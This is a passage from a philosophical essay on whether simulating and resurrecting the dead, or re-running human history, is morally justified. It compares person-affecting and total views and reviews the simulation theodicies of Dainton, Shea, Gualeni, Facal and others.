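If Clara doesn't create Nora, nobody misses out, but if she doesn't recreate Anna, a woman who lived and may have wanted to go on living gets nothing more. A person-affecting view therefore seems to favor recreating Anna, provided the re-run person would be Anna.

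The critic replied that this misdescribes the decision. Whoever creates the mind is choosing between two possible new ones, one modelled on a mind that once existed and the other on a better design, and neither exists yet. A defender of the dead answered that Anna does exist if we think of time as a fourth dimension, because her life occupies a stretch of the past while Nora's occupies no part of time. The defender added that people often do things because a dead friend would have wanted them to.

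The critic is right that neither woman is waiting anywhere, so Clara hurts neither of them by delaying. But the past can still affect what Clara owes. She can keep or break a promise to her dead mother, while nobody has promised Nora anything. If Pitcher was right that a person's wishes can fail after her death, Anna also has something at stake that Nora doesn't. This supports recreating Anna most if she signed a request to come back, and hardly at all if she never thought about it. If she refused, it counts in favour of creating Nora.

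The critic also argued that in a big enough universe, even a mind like Nora's has probably arisen somewhere by chance, so both women have existed before and Anna has no advantage. The defender thought we should ignore minds that have no causal connection with us. A town deciding whether to pave over a forest considers what the neighbours want, but not what forest-loving machines in some unreachable part of the universe would prefer.

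People who hold the pattern view can't easily use that approach here, though it seems a sensible way to plan a car park. If a woman exactly like Nora once lived and died in a distant galaxy, their view implies that Clara would be bringing her back by creating Nora. To deny this, they have to say that causal history matters after all, which is most of what people who hold the continuity view claim about Anna.

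### The non-identity problem

On the continuity view, the re-run person and Nora are both new, and Clara faces a version of the *non-identity problem*, which Derek Parfit made famous. In this problem, a choice seems wrong because of how somebody's life goes, yet any other choice would have meant that this person never lived. In Parfit's example, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child now and gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. The boy can't complain that she made him worse off, because he would never have existed if she had waited. Most people still think she had a good reason to wait.

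The re-run person is in the boy's position. If Clara had chosen Nora, the re-run person would never have lived, so as long as her life is worth living, being re-run does not make her worse off, even with the fire. On a strict person-affecting view, Clara therefore does nothing wrong in choosing the re-run person. Shiffrin would disagree, because on her account the burning still harms the re-run person.

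Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. This principle implies that Clara should choose Nora. On the pattern view the question changes, because Anna has already lived and so doesn't owe her existence to Clara's choice.

The defender accused the critic of relying on a much more extreme view, which the defender called the Impersonal Total Principle. It holds that only the total amount of good and bad experience matters, not who has it. If that were true, killing a man and replacing him with somebody equally happy would not be wrong. The defender also thought that choosing to have unhealthy triplets would be worse than choosing to have a single unhealthy child, but under the principle, having the triplets would be better if their lives contained more happiness in total.

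The critic denied claiming this. They only doubted that personal identity matters, and thought rules against killing would still make sense because people who might die at any moment live in fear. That seems a weak account of why murder is wrong, but the case for Nora doesn't depend on it. Each of Clara's options results in one person, and Parfit's principle covers that choice without justifying the triplets or the killing.

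The defender proposed replacing the total principle with the view that experiences are worth more when memory and character link them into a life, and that some suffering may be worth accepting for those links. But memory and character would link Nora's centuries just as well as Anna's. Anna's second life has only one extra link, to the 75 years before it, and a blunted simulation would preserve most of that link.

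The critic said that dying in 40 years is no great matter to someone who doesn't think they will be the same person tomorrow. Anyone tempted by this doubt about identity must also accept that the woman who burns isn't the woman who gets the reward. In that case, Clara can't tell the woman who burns that the second life will make it up to her.

### Adding up the burns and the good years

Most defenders of resurrection believe that the second life can make up for the pain. Cannell says a finite amount of suffering may matter little compared with an afterlife of tremendous joy. He speculates that the suffering might make the joy greater at first, by contrast, though giving the person a memory of the fire could presumably do the same without simulating the fire. *Very accurate ancestor simulation* makes the same argument for countless people, over a hoped-for infinite period.

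An example with invented figures shows what such claims depend on. Count each good day of the second life as +1, so 1,000 good years come to 365,000. Suppose one day of burning cancels out 1,000 good days, so the fire subtracts 30,000, and the other good and bad days of Anna's first life balance out. Her total is then 335,000. Nora doesn't need a first life, so Clara can use those 75 years of computing to give her 1,075 good years, worth about 392,000.

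| How suffering counts | Re-run Anna | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Total view: the same as happiness | 335,000 | 392,000 |
| Ten times as much | 65,000 | 392,000 |
| Twenty times as much | −235,000 | 392,000 |
| Nothing can outweigh the fire | Negative, however long her second life | 392,000, if she never feels such pain |

On the total view, the good years outweigh the fire. Anna's total would be negative only if the day of burning outweighed more than 12,000 good days, or about 33 years. But Clara should still choose Nora, because Nora's total is higher as long as the burning is bad at all.

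Clara's own happiness could reverse this. If she will also live for 1,000 years, having her mother back would close the gap by making each of her days better by about 16 per cent of a good day. The result would then depend mostly on how much Clara misses her mother, which seems a poor reason to have someone else suffer being burned.

The total view also has an awkward consequence that doesn't depend on the fire. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* discusses "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could get far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. If Nora enjoys each day ten times as much as Anna would, her total is nearly four million, and Clara should choose her even over an Anna who had never had a bad day. By the same reasoning, Clara should hand over any computer time she was saving for herself. People who find that too demanding already think that something besides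 the total matters, and they can give the same reason for choosing Anna.

If suffering gets extra weight, Anna's life is still worth creating at ten times the weight of happiness, but not at a little over twelve times. Nobody knows how to measure this weight, or even how to separate it from the guess that a day of burning cancels 1,000 good days. A defender of creating Anna can also offset any finite weight by promising more good years. At twenty times the weight, 1,644 good years would be enough.

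More time doesn't help if some pain is so bad that nothing can outweigh it. People in agony sometimes say that no reward could make it worth going through, and it seems presumptuous to tell them they're wrong. But it's difficult to say where such pain begins. Suppose enough good days can outweigh a burn at one temperature but not a burn one degree hotter. Then a million years of the cooler burn, with enough happiness added, would be better than a minute of the hotter one, and it is hard to believe that one degree makes so much difference.

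This view doesn't clearly favor creating Nora either. In 1,000 years, she too might have an accident. A commenter mentioned the philosopher David Pearce's idea of beings who feel only degrees of pleasure. A drop in pleasure would warn them of danger, so they would never need pain. If Nora were like that, Clara could create her without any risk of agony. But the critic who proposed creating new people also leaned strongly towards negative utilitarianism, which in its pure form counts only the reduction of suffering. On that view, Nora's happiness gives Clara no reason to create her, and leaving the computer switched off would be just as good.

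On a person-affecting view, Nora's column doesn't count, because not creating her is bad for nobody. On the pattern view, Clara then only has to ask whether Anna's own total is positive. If it is, Clara has some reason to bring Anna back, but hardly a duty, since a positive total doesn't show that Clara may burn her without consent.

### If the second life never comes

All these figures assume that the re-run person gets the second life as a reward. The suffering comes first, and Clara might die, run out of money or lose interest before the second life begins. *Very accurate ancestor simulation* admits that many events besides the end of the universe could endanger the simulated paradise.

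If the second life has a probability *p* of happening, it is worth *p* × 365,000, and the fire still subtracts 30,000. The two amounts are equal when *p* is about 8 per cent, so that is the minimum chance Clara needs on the total view, with these figures. If suffering counts ten times as much, she needs 82 per cent, and if it counts twenty times as much, even certainty isn't enough.

The second life could also begin but end early. If it has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, it will last about 99 years on average, and Anna's total on the total view falls from 335,000 to about 6,000. At 2 per cent, it will last about 49 years on average, and the total is negative. Many companies and governments have failed to last 49 years, so a promise of 1,000 years is worth little unless somebody can say who will keep the computer running.

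The longer the promised second life, the less the risk seems to matter. If it lasted 10,000 years, a probability of 0.8 per cent would be enough, and if it were infinite, any probability above zero would be. A one-in-a-billion chance of paradise would then justify burning anybody, which is a good reason to leave infinite rewards out of the calculation.

A hostile simulator is much more dangerous than a bankrupt one. If someone took over the computer and made every day of the 1,000 years as bad as a day of burning, that life would count as minus 365 million. Even if the good life is otherwise certain, Anna's total turns negative once the chance of a takeover passes about one in 1,100. Turchin hopes that friendly AIs resurrecting people could "astronomically" outnumber hostile ones. They would need to, because at 1,000 to one the tortured lives would cancel out the good ones and leave only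 the suffering of the fire. This risk is nearly as strong an argument against creating Nora.

Failed attempts also lower the chance of a second life. *Resurrection is merely a technical challenge* suggests watching a simulated life for any divergence from the real one, such as the wrong choice of college, then changing some parameters and starting again. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, and the failures show up after the fire, each woman who burns has a one in ten chance of a second life. That is just above the 8 per cent Clara needs on the total view, but it is enough only because that view lets one woman's happiness offset the pain of the other nine.

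At the very least, Clara should secure the second life before she starts the first. She could set aside the money, choose successors who can't spend it on something else, and have someone else test the machine that will run the second life. Surgeons routinely take a similar precaution when they check that someone will be available to close an incision before they make it.

### Righting past wrongs without repeating them

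The forum proposal is to right past wrongs by giving people with tragic lives a second chance. Its author usually holds a total view but was drawn to this person-affecting idea. They didn't think it worth pursuing now, because reducing the risk of human extinction seemed far more important.

Under the proposal, a rich future civilisation would use DNA, diaries and what all human minds have in common to generate many slightly different versions of each dead person, hoping that at least one would come very close. This doesn't require anyone to live the old life again. The author guessed that between a thousand and a million versions might be enough, but admitted making up the figure. One possible test is whether the dead person would probably have recognised themselves in one of the versions.

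A commenter thought this was hopeless, because even a pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, and a brain has some 82 billion neurons. The commenter argued that no number of guesses would find the right arrangement, and that nobody could recognise it if one did. This objection rules out finding an exact copy, but it is weaker against finding someone Anna would have recognised, because many different arrangements of neurons could produce much the same woman.

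The method has other drawbacks. Clara would owe a good life to every version of Anna she woke, so a million versions would use as much computing as a million Noras. The author also worried that if past people were much less happy than the minds a future civilisation could design, simulating them would mean giving up a great deal of happiness. The author answered that past people might choose to modify their own minds in ways that helped them flourish.

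But re-running Anna's life is a strange way to put right what happened to her. Ben wronged her by beating her, and a simulator who repeats the beating creates another wrong that somebody has to make up for. Creating a rough version of Anna, with a supplied memory of her childhood and a good life ahead of her, would at least not add to the wrongs. On the pattern view, this version might be close enough to Anna for the good life to count as redress. On the continuity view, she is a new person, as Nora would be, and nothing Clara does for her can make up for what happened to Anna.

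## A simulated world whose maker must justify its suffering

Suppose a future civilisation adopts Turchin's plan in full and re-runs human history, so that everybody who ever lived can have a second life. It would cause Anna's burns again, along with every plague, famine and massacre in the records. Philosophers have written a good deal about the makers of such worlds, mostly out of curiosity about whether we live in one.

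### A ban on simulating ancestors

Bostrom's 2003 paper made that question famous. He argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can simulate their ancestors in detail, almost none of the survivors choose to do it, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. He mentioned that the survivors might all ban such simulations because of the suffering inside them, but added that "it is not clear that creating a human race is immoral". Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, thinks this passage is outdated, partly because philosophers now think more about what people would owe the artificial beings they create.

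Bostrom's doubt is reasonable if the human race is new, because its makers could hope that things would go well. But simulators who re-run history already know how it went. When they start simulating the fourteenth century, they know that the plague is coming and roughly how many people it will kill.

Dainton (2002), in *Innocence Lost*, asks whether it might be wrong not to simulate human history. That history contained immense misery but also immense happiness, and most people are glad to have existed, so most of the simulated people would be glad too. But the people who would be glad can't accept pain on behalf of the others.

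Dainton considers the objection that a simulated life is worth less than a real one, and that nobody should impose on others a kind of life they would avoid themselves. He thinks the objection applies at most to lives that a program determines from start to finish. If simulated people make their own decisions, and live among others who do the same, he sees no reason the lack of a physical world should matter much.

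This reply works less well for a re-run history than for an invented one. Steering people towards what the records show makes their lives more like dictated ones, and replacing some of them with stand-ins leaves the rest with fewer real people around them. A re-run that is both accurate and merciful may therefore give someone a poorer life than the one it copies, even if every experience feels the same.

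Dainton takes deception more seriously. Anyone who simulates history deceives billions of people for thousands of years of their time. He contrasts this with a tired worker in the 22nd century who chooses to spend two days in a simulated England during the Napoleonic wars, believing while there that he belongs. The worker deceives only himself, and Dainton sees nothing wrong with it. On the pattern view, Anna's signed request makes her a little like the worker, but her simulated life lasts 75 years, and the other people in the simulation didn't ask to be there.

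Dainton doubts that anyone will ban realistic simulations, because people will want them for entertainment. Most won't worry about the consequences until they have tried one, and by then billions will exist. A ban would also have to last forever to reassure anybody that their own life was real. These are reasons to expect such simulations, but they don't excuse the people who run them.

### Blaming whoever made our world

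Years later, Dainton, in *Natural evil*, used simulations to defend belief in God. He was concerned with natural evils, which are sufferings that no human choice causes, such as those from earthquakes and many diseases. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An all-powerful and perfectly good God would not have made a world with as much natural evil as ours. Cancer kills about 80,000 children a year, for example. Humans have one copy of a gene that suppresses tumours, while elephants have twenty.
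2. So if God exists, God did not make our world directly.
3. Advanced technology may allow people to create worlds with conscious inhabitants. These makers would be neither all-powerful nor perfectly good, so their worlds could easily contain diseases and earthquakes.
4. Someone who is sure that God exists should therefore take seriously the idea that God made an outer world with much less natural evil, and that people in it made ours.

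Dainton says that our world contains disease because its designers put it there, just as the designers of the *Grand Theft Auto* games put violence in them.

Many believers think God allows people to do wrong because free will is so valuable. Crummett (2020), in *The real advantages of the simulation solution*, explains that this defence would also cover earthquakes if simulators caused them by doing wrong. Older versions blamed demons, or the disobedience of Adam and Eve. Crummett thinks simulators fit the evidence better in some ways, since animals suffered for hundreds of millions of years before humans existed to disobey. He doesn't claim that the argument succeeds overall.

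He suggests that the simulators acted from malice or recklessness. Perhaps they didn't realise that we would be conscious, but they must have known there was some chance of it and went ahead anyway. The defence works only if they did wrong. If they had a good enough reason to include earthquakes, God might have had one too, and believers wouldn't need the simulators to explain them.

### Whether resurrection would excuse them

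Simulators who wanted to bring back the dead would have a better motive than the ones Crummett describes. They also couldn't be the makers in Dainton's story, who add natural evils that the outer world mostly lacks. An accurate re-run would contain the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 only because an earlier Lisbon had one, so a believer would still have to explain the first earthquake.

But people who repeat a disaster are still responsible for the repetition. The resurrectors want to help the people they hurt, so they aren't malicious, but they may be reckless. Crummett's programmers gamble on whether the people in their simulation can feel, while the resurrectors expect them to feel and gamble on whether they are the people who died. If the continuity view is right, they are not, and the resurrectors have made buildings collapse on thousands of strangers.

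In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, Schwitzgebel writes that if our simulators could have given Hitler a heart attack and chose not to, they look cruel or at best grossly irresponsible. He imagines one of them as an artist who forbids anyone to touch Hitler because the perfection of his work requires the Holocaust.

The resurrectors would have to say something uncomfortably similar. If Hitler dies in 1930, different couples meet and have different children, and the simulation no longer produces most of the people who were born later. Their reason is far better than the artist's, because they want to save those people from death. But they would be killing millions again to recreate others accurately, and the early removal that spared Rosa's sons wouldn't work where the persecution lasted for years. Resurrection might justify pain that a person needs for their own return, but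 it doesn't justify making them suffer so that someone else's return is accurate.

### Three approaches to ethics

In *Reality+*, Chalmers asks when it is permissible to create a simulation. Cosmologists can simulate galaxies without an ethics board's approval, but he thinks the serious problems begin when a simulation includes minds. He imagines an intelligence agency that builds people with fully simulated brains and tortures them to study how they react. He finds this horrific if these people can suffer. The book also describes three broad approaches to ethics, which offer different ways to judge a re-run history.

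*Consequentialists* judge actions by their results. They would allow the simulation if it had a better balance of good and bad results than any alternative. That comparison depends on the arithmetic that favoured Nora over Anna. Some consequentialists judge general rules this way instead of individual acts. Chalmers discusses a hospital that could save four patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. A rule against this may have the best results overall, because the hospital system will work better. But Chalmers then asks about a rule that permits killing whenever it saves more lives and no one will ever know.

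That possibility is remote in a hospital but normal in a simulation. The people inside don't know anyone is using them, so they won't lose trust in anybody. One of the main reasons consequentialists give for respecting people's rights therefore hardly protects simulated people. A rule for simulators would have to rest on something else, such as the fear that people who get used to burning simulated strangers will treat everyone worse.

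*Duty-based* ethics gives simulated people firmer protection, because it holds that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they produce the best results. A duty not to hurt people without their consent makes it hard to justify re-running a whole history, since nearly everyone in it died without hearing of the idea of being simulated. The simulators might still be allowed to run the parts for which they could reasonably presume consent.

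*Virtue ethics* concerns character. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1958 that people should stop calling actions right or wrong and use more precise words, such as "unjust", "brave" and "kind". On one version, a kind act is one a kind person would do. Chalmers notes the common complaint that virtue ethics gives no clear instructions, but the precise words are useful here because more than one can apply at once. The simulators may be loving towards the dead but unjust to the man in the next bed. It is also hard to imagine a kind person watching the plague spread through a city a second time and checking that enough people had died.

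### Excuses that theologians have given God

Theologians have long looked for *theodicies*, reasons that would justify God in allowing suffering. In *The Problem of Evil in Virtual Worlds*, Shea (2017) tests whether the same reasons could excuse the human maker of a simulated world.

His example begins with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users whatever pleasant experiences they like. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, and Shea thinks this is partly because nothing they did inside would matter. So he imagines a better machine, full of conscious artificial people whom the user can really help. But the user can help them only if their lives go badly in some way, which leads to this argument:

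1. Any virtual world worth creating, from the user's point of view, contains a significant amount of suffering or other evil.
2. It is wrong to create such a world if you could create one with less.
3. The user could create one with less.
4. So it is wrong to create any virtual world that the user would find worth creating.

The resurrectors could object to the third step that, although they could make a gentler world, perhaps no gentler world would produce Anna. This objection isn't enough, because the second step compares their world with every other world they could make, including one full of people like Nora. They have to argue that bringing back the dead is important enough to justify the extra suffering.

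Many theologians say free will is valuable enough to justify the harm people do with it. Shea doesn't think this excuses a human who builds a simulated world. If someone builds a world like a combat game, its villains may be responsible for their crimes, but the maker is responsible too, because the maker could have built a more peaceful world. Shea grants that human makers can't predict individual choices, so no one can expect them to find a world in which everyone freely behaves well.

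Simulators who re-run history can't use even that defence, because they know from the records what Ben did. If they correct him whenever he is about to spare his sister, they can't blame his free choice for the blows. Free choice also doesn't excuse an accidental fire.

Some theologians justify accidents by arguing that nobody could learn or plan without regular natural laws. Shea answers that a simulation's makers could keep the laws and change the starting conditions, for instance by leaving out dangerous germs. The resurrectors can't leave out the plague without losing the people whose lives it shaped. But they could simulate bodies and germs exactly according to the laws and still reduce the pain.

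**Growth of character.** Another traditional reason, which Shea takes from the theologian John Hick, is that suffering gives people the chance to become better. Shea thinks limited human makers couldn't design a world that did this. The resurrectors don't have to, since the original history already produced whatever courage Anna had. But for the same reason, they don't need to burn her to make her brave, provided they know enough to give her that courage along with the memory.

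A defender could reply that courage is worth less if somebody just gives it to you. On the pattern view, though, Anna earned hers the first time. On the continuity view, the re-run person would have to earn her own, but burning a stranger for 30 days to improve her character is hard to defend. Suffering also doesn't reliably improve people. The man in the next bed died of it, and *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* rightly scorns the idea that a child who starves to death is getting the best chance to flourish.

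**An afterlife.** Shea doubts that human makers could compensate people with an afterlife. One of endless pleasure would be Nozick's experience machine again, and people would find it empty. If the makers instead offered a meaningful world full of new people who needed help, those people would suffer and need an afterlife too, and so on without end.

The resurrectors can avoid this regress, because Anna would spend her second life with people who had also come back. They would have plenty to do for each other without anyone creating new victims. Such a life might well be worth having, but if it is only compensation, it faces the same objection as Schwitzgebel's pay rise.

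The resurrectors have a better argument than that. They can say that without the first life there would be no Anna to enjoy the second. An all-powerful God could presumably have started with heaven, so believers need a further reason for the life before it. The resurrectors' argument is the most promising of the three excuses, but it works only if the re-run person is Anna, the pain is necessary and the simulators secure the second life before they start.

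Shea concludes that the traditional reasons help show what a virtual world needs to be acceptable, but aren't enough to justify one with a lot of suffering. He thinks the inhabitants must be able to run their own lives and find out what sort of world they live in. He compares makers who hide the truth to parents who hide important facts about family genetics from their adult children.

An accurate life re-run fails both requirements, since the simulator steers Anna's decisions and tells her the truth only after her simulated death, when she can't use it to avoid anything. Shea allows that a more important purpose, such as research that helps people in other worlds, might justify more suffering than a user's wish for a meaningful life would. Resurrection seems at least as important, and the sufferers could benefit from it themselves. It might justify hiding the truth for 75 years from a woman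 who asked for that, but it would hardly justify hiding it from billions of people who didn't.

### First attempts, useful knowledge and forgotten worlds

Gualeni approaches the problem from inside the simulation. He assumes that a technologically advanced civilisation would probably be morally advanced as well, and asks how decent simulators could have made a world as painful as ours. He finds three possibilities:

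- Ours was the first simulation to produce beings who matter morally, and the simulators didn't expect it.
- They expected to gain knowledge that would do enough good to outweigh the suffering.
- They forgot about the simulation and left it running.

None of these helps the resurrectors much. They mean to produce people, and they know how the history went, so they can't claim that the suffering surprised them. Gualeni also thinks the first excuse works only once, because simulators who have seen the suffering should not run another such world. A project that expects nine failures before a success could use that excuse only for the first failure. The second possibility, he points out, resembles the usual defence of painful experiments on animals. Few people would accept that defence for experiments on humans. Forgetting a world full of people is negligence, and it would be worse if the simulators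 had promised those people a second life.

Gualeni thinks simulators with complete control would never leave suffering in place, because they could always rewind the simulation and edit it out. From the inhabitants' point of view, he says, the suffering would then never have happened. If that were right, the simulators could solve the whole problem by running the fire at full strength, recording how it changed Anna, rewinding to the night before and giving her the changes without the pain. But somebody would already have burned for 30 days, and erasing her memory wouldn't change that.

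### Would moral simulators re-run history?

In *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, Facal (2024) turns the problem of evil into an argument that we probably aren't simulated. People have gradually extended moral concern to more and more beings. If this continues, anyone able to simulate a world like ours will probably regard its inhabitants as moral subjects. They would be reluctant to create a world with this much suffering, so the suffering around us makes it less likely that we live in a simulation. Facal presents this as a probabilistic argument, not a proof.

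A supporter of resurrection can reply that moral progress might have the opposite effect, because a civilisation that cares about more and more beings may come to care about the dead and might re-run history for their sake. Facal's argument would then leave out the one motive that grows stronger as simulators become kinder.

The reply has some force, but this motive would produce few simulations. Facal quotes an estimate by Chalmers that at least one in ten unsimulated populations will each create a thousand simulated ones of about the same size. Simulated people would then outnumber unsimulated people by a hundred to one. But simulators who only want to rescue their own dead need to run their history just once. If one in ten populations did that and nobody ran any other simulations, there would be one simulated population for every ten unsimulated ones, and our chance of being simulated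 would be about 9 per cent. If each of them needed ten full attempts, our chance would rise to 50 per cent, but most simulated people would be in failed attempts.

Facal also thinks an outright ban is unlikely, because simulations are so useful and somebody would probably break it. That worry also makes moral progress less reassuring, since a few cruel simulators with enough computing power could create more suffering people than all the kind ones put together.

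The suffering around us is also weak evidence against a merciful simulator. Kind resurrectors would blunt the worst pain and replace many of the victims with stand-ins that feel nothing, but they would leave the newspapers and hospital records unchanged, so the re-run would look just as terrible as the original to most people inside it. Even somebody who remembers agony couldn't be sure that anyone had felt it, because the simulators might have supplied the memory. Only a person currently in unbearable pain would have good evidence that no merciful simulator was running her life.
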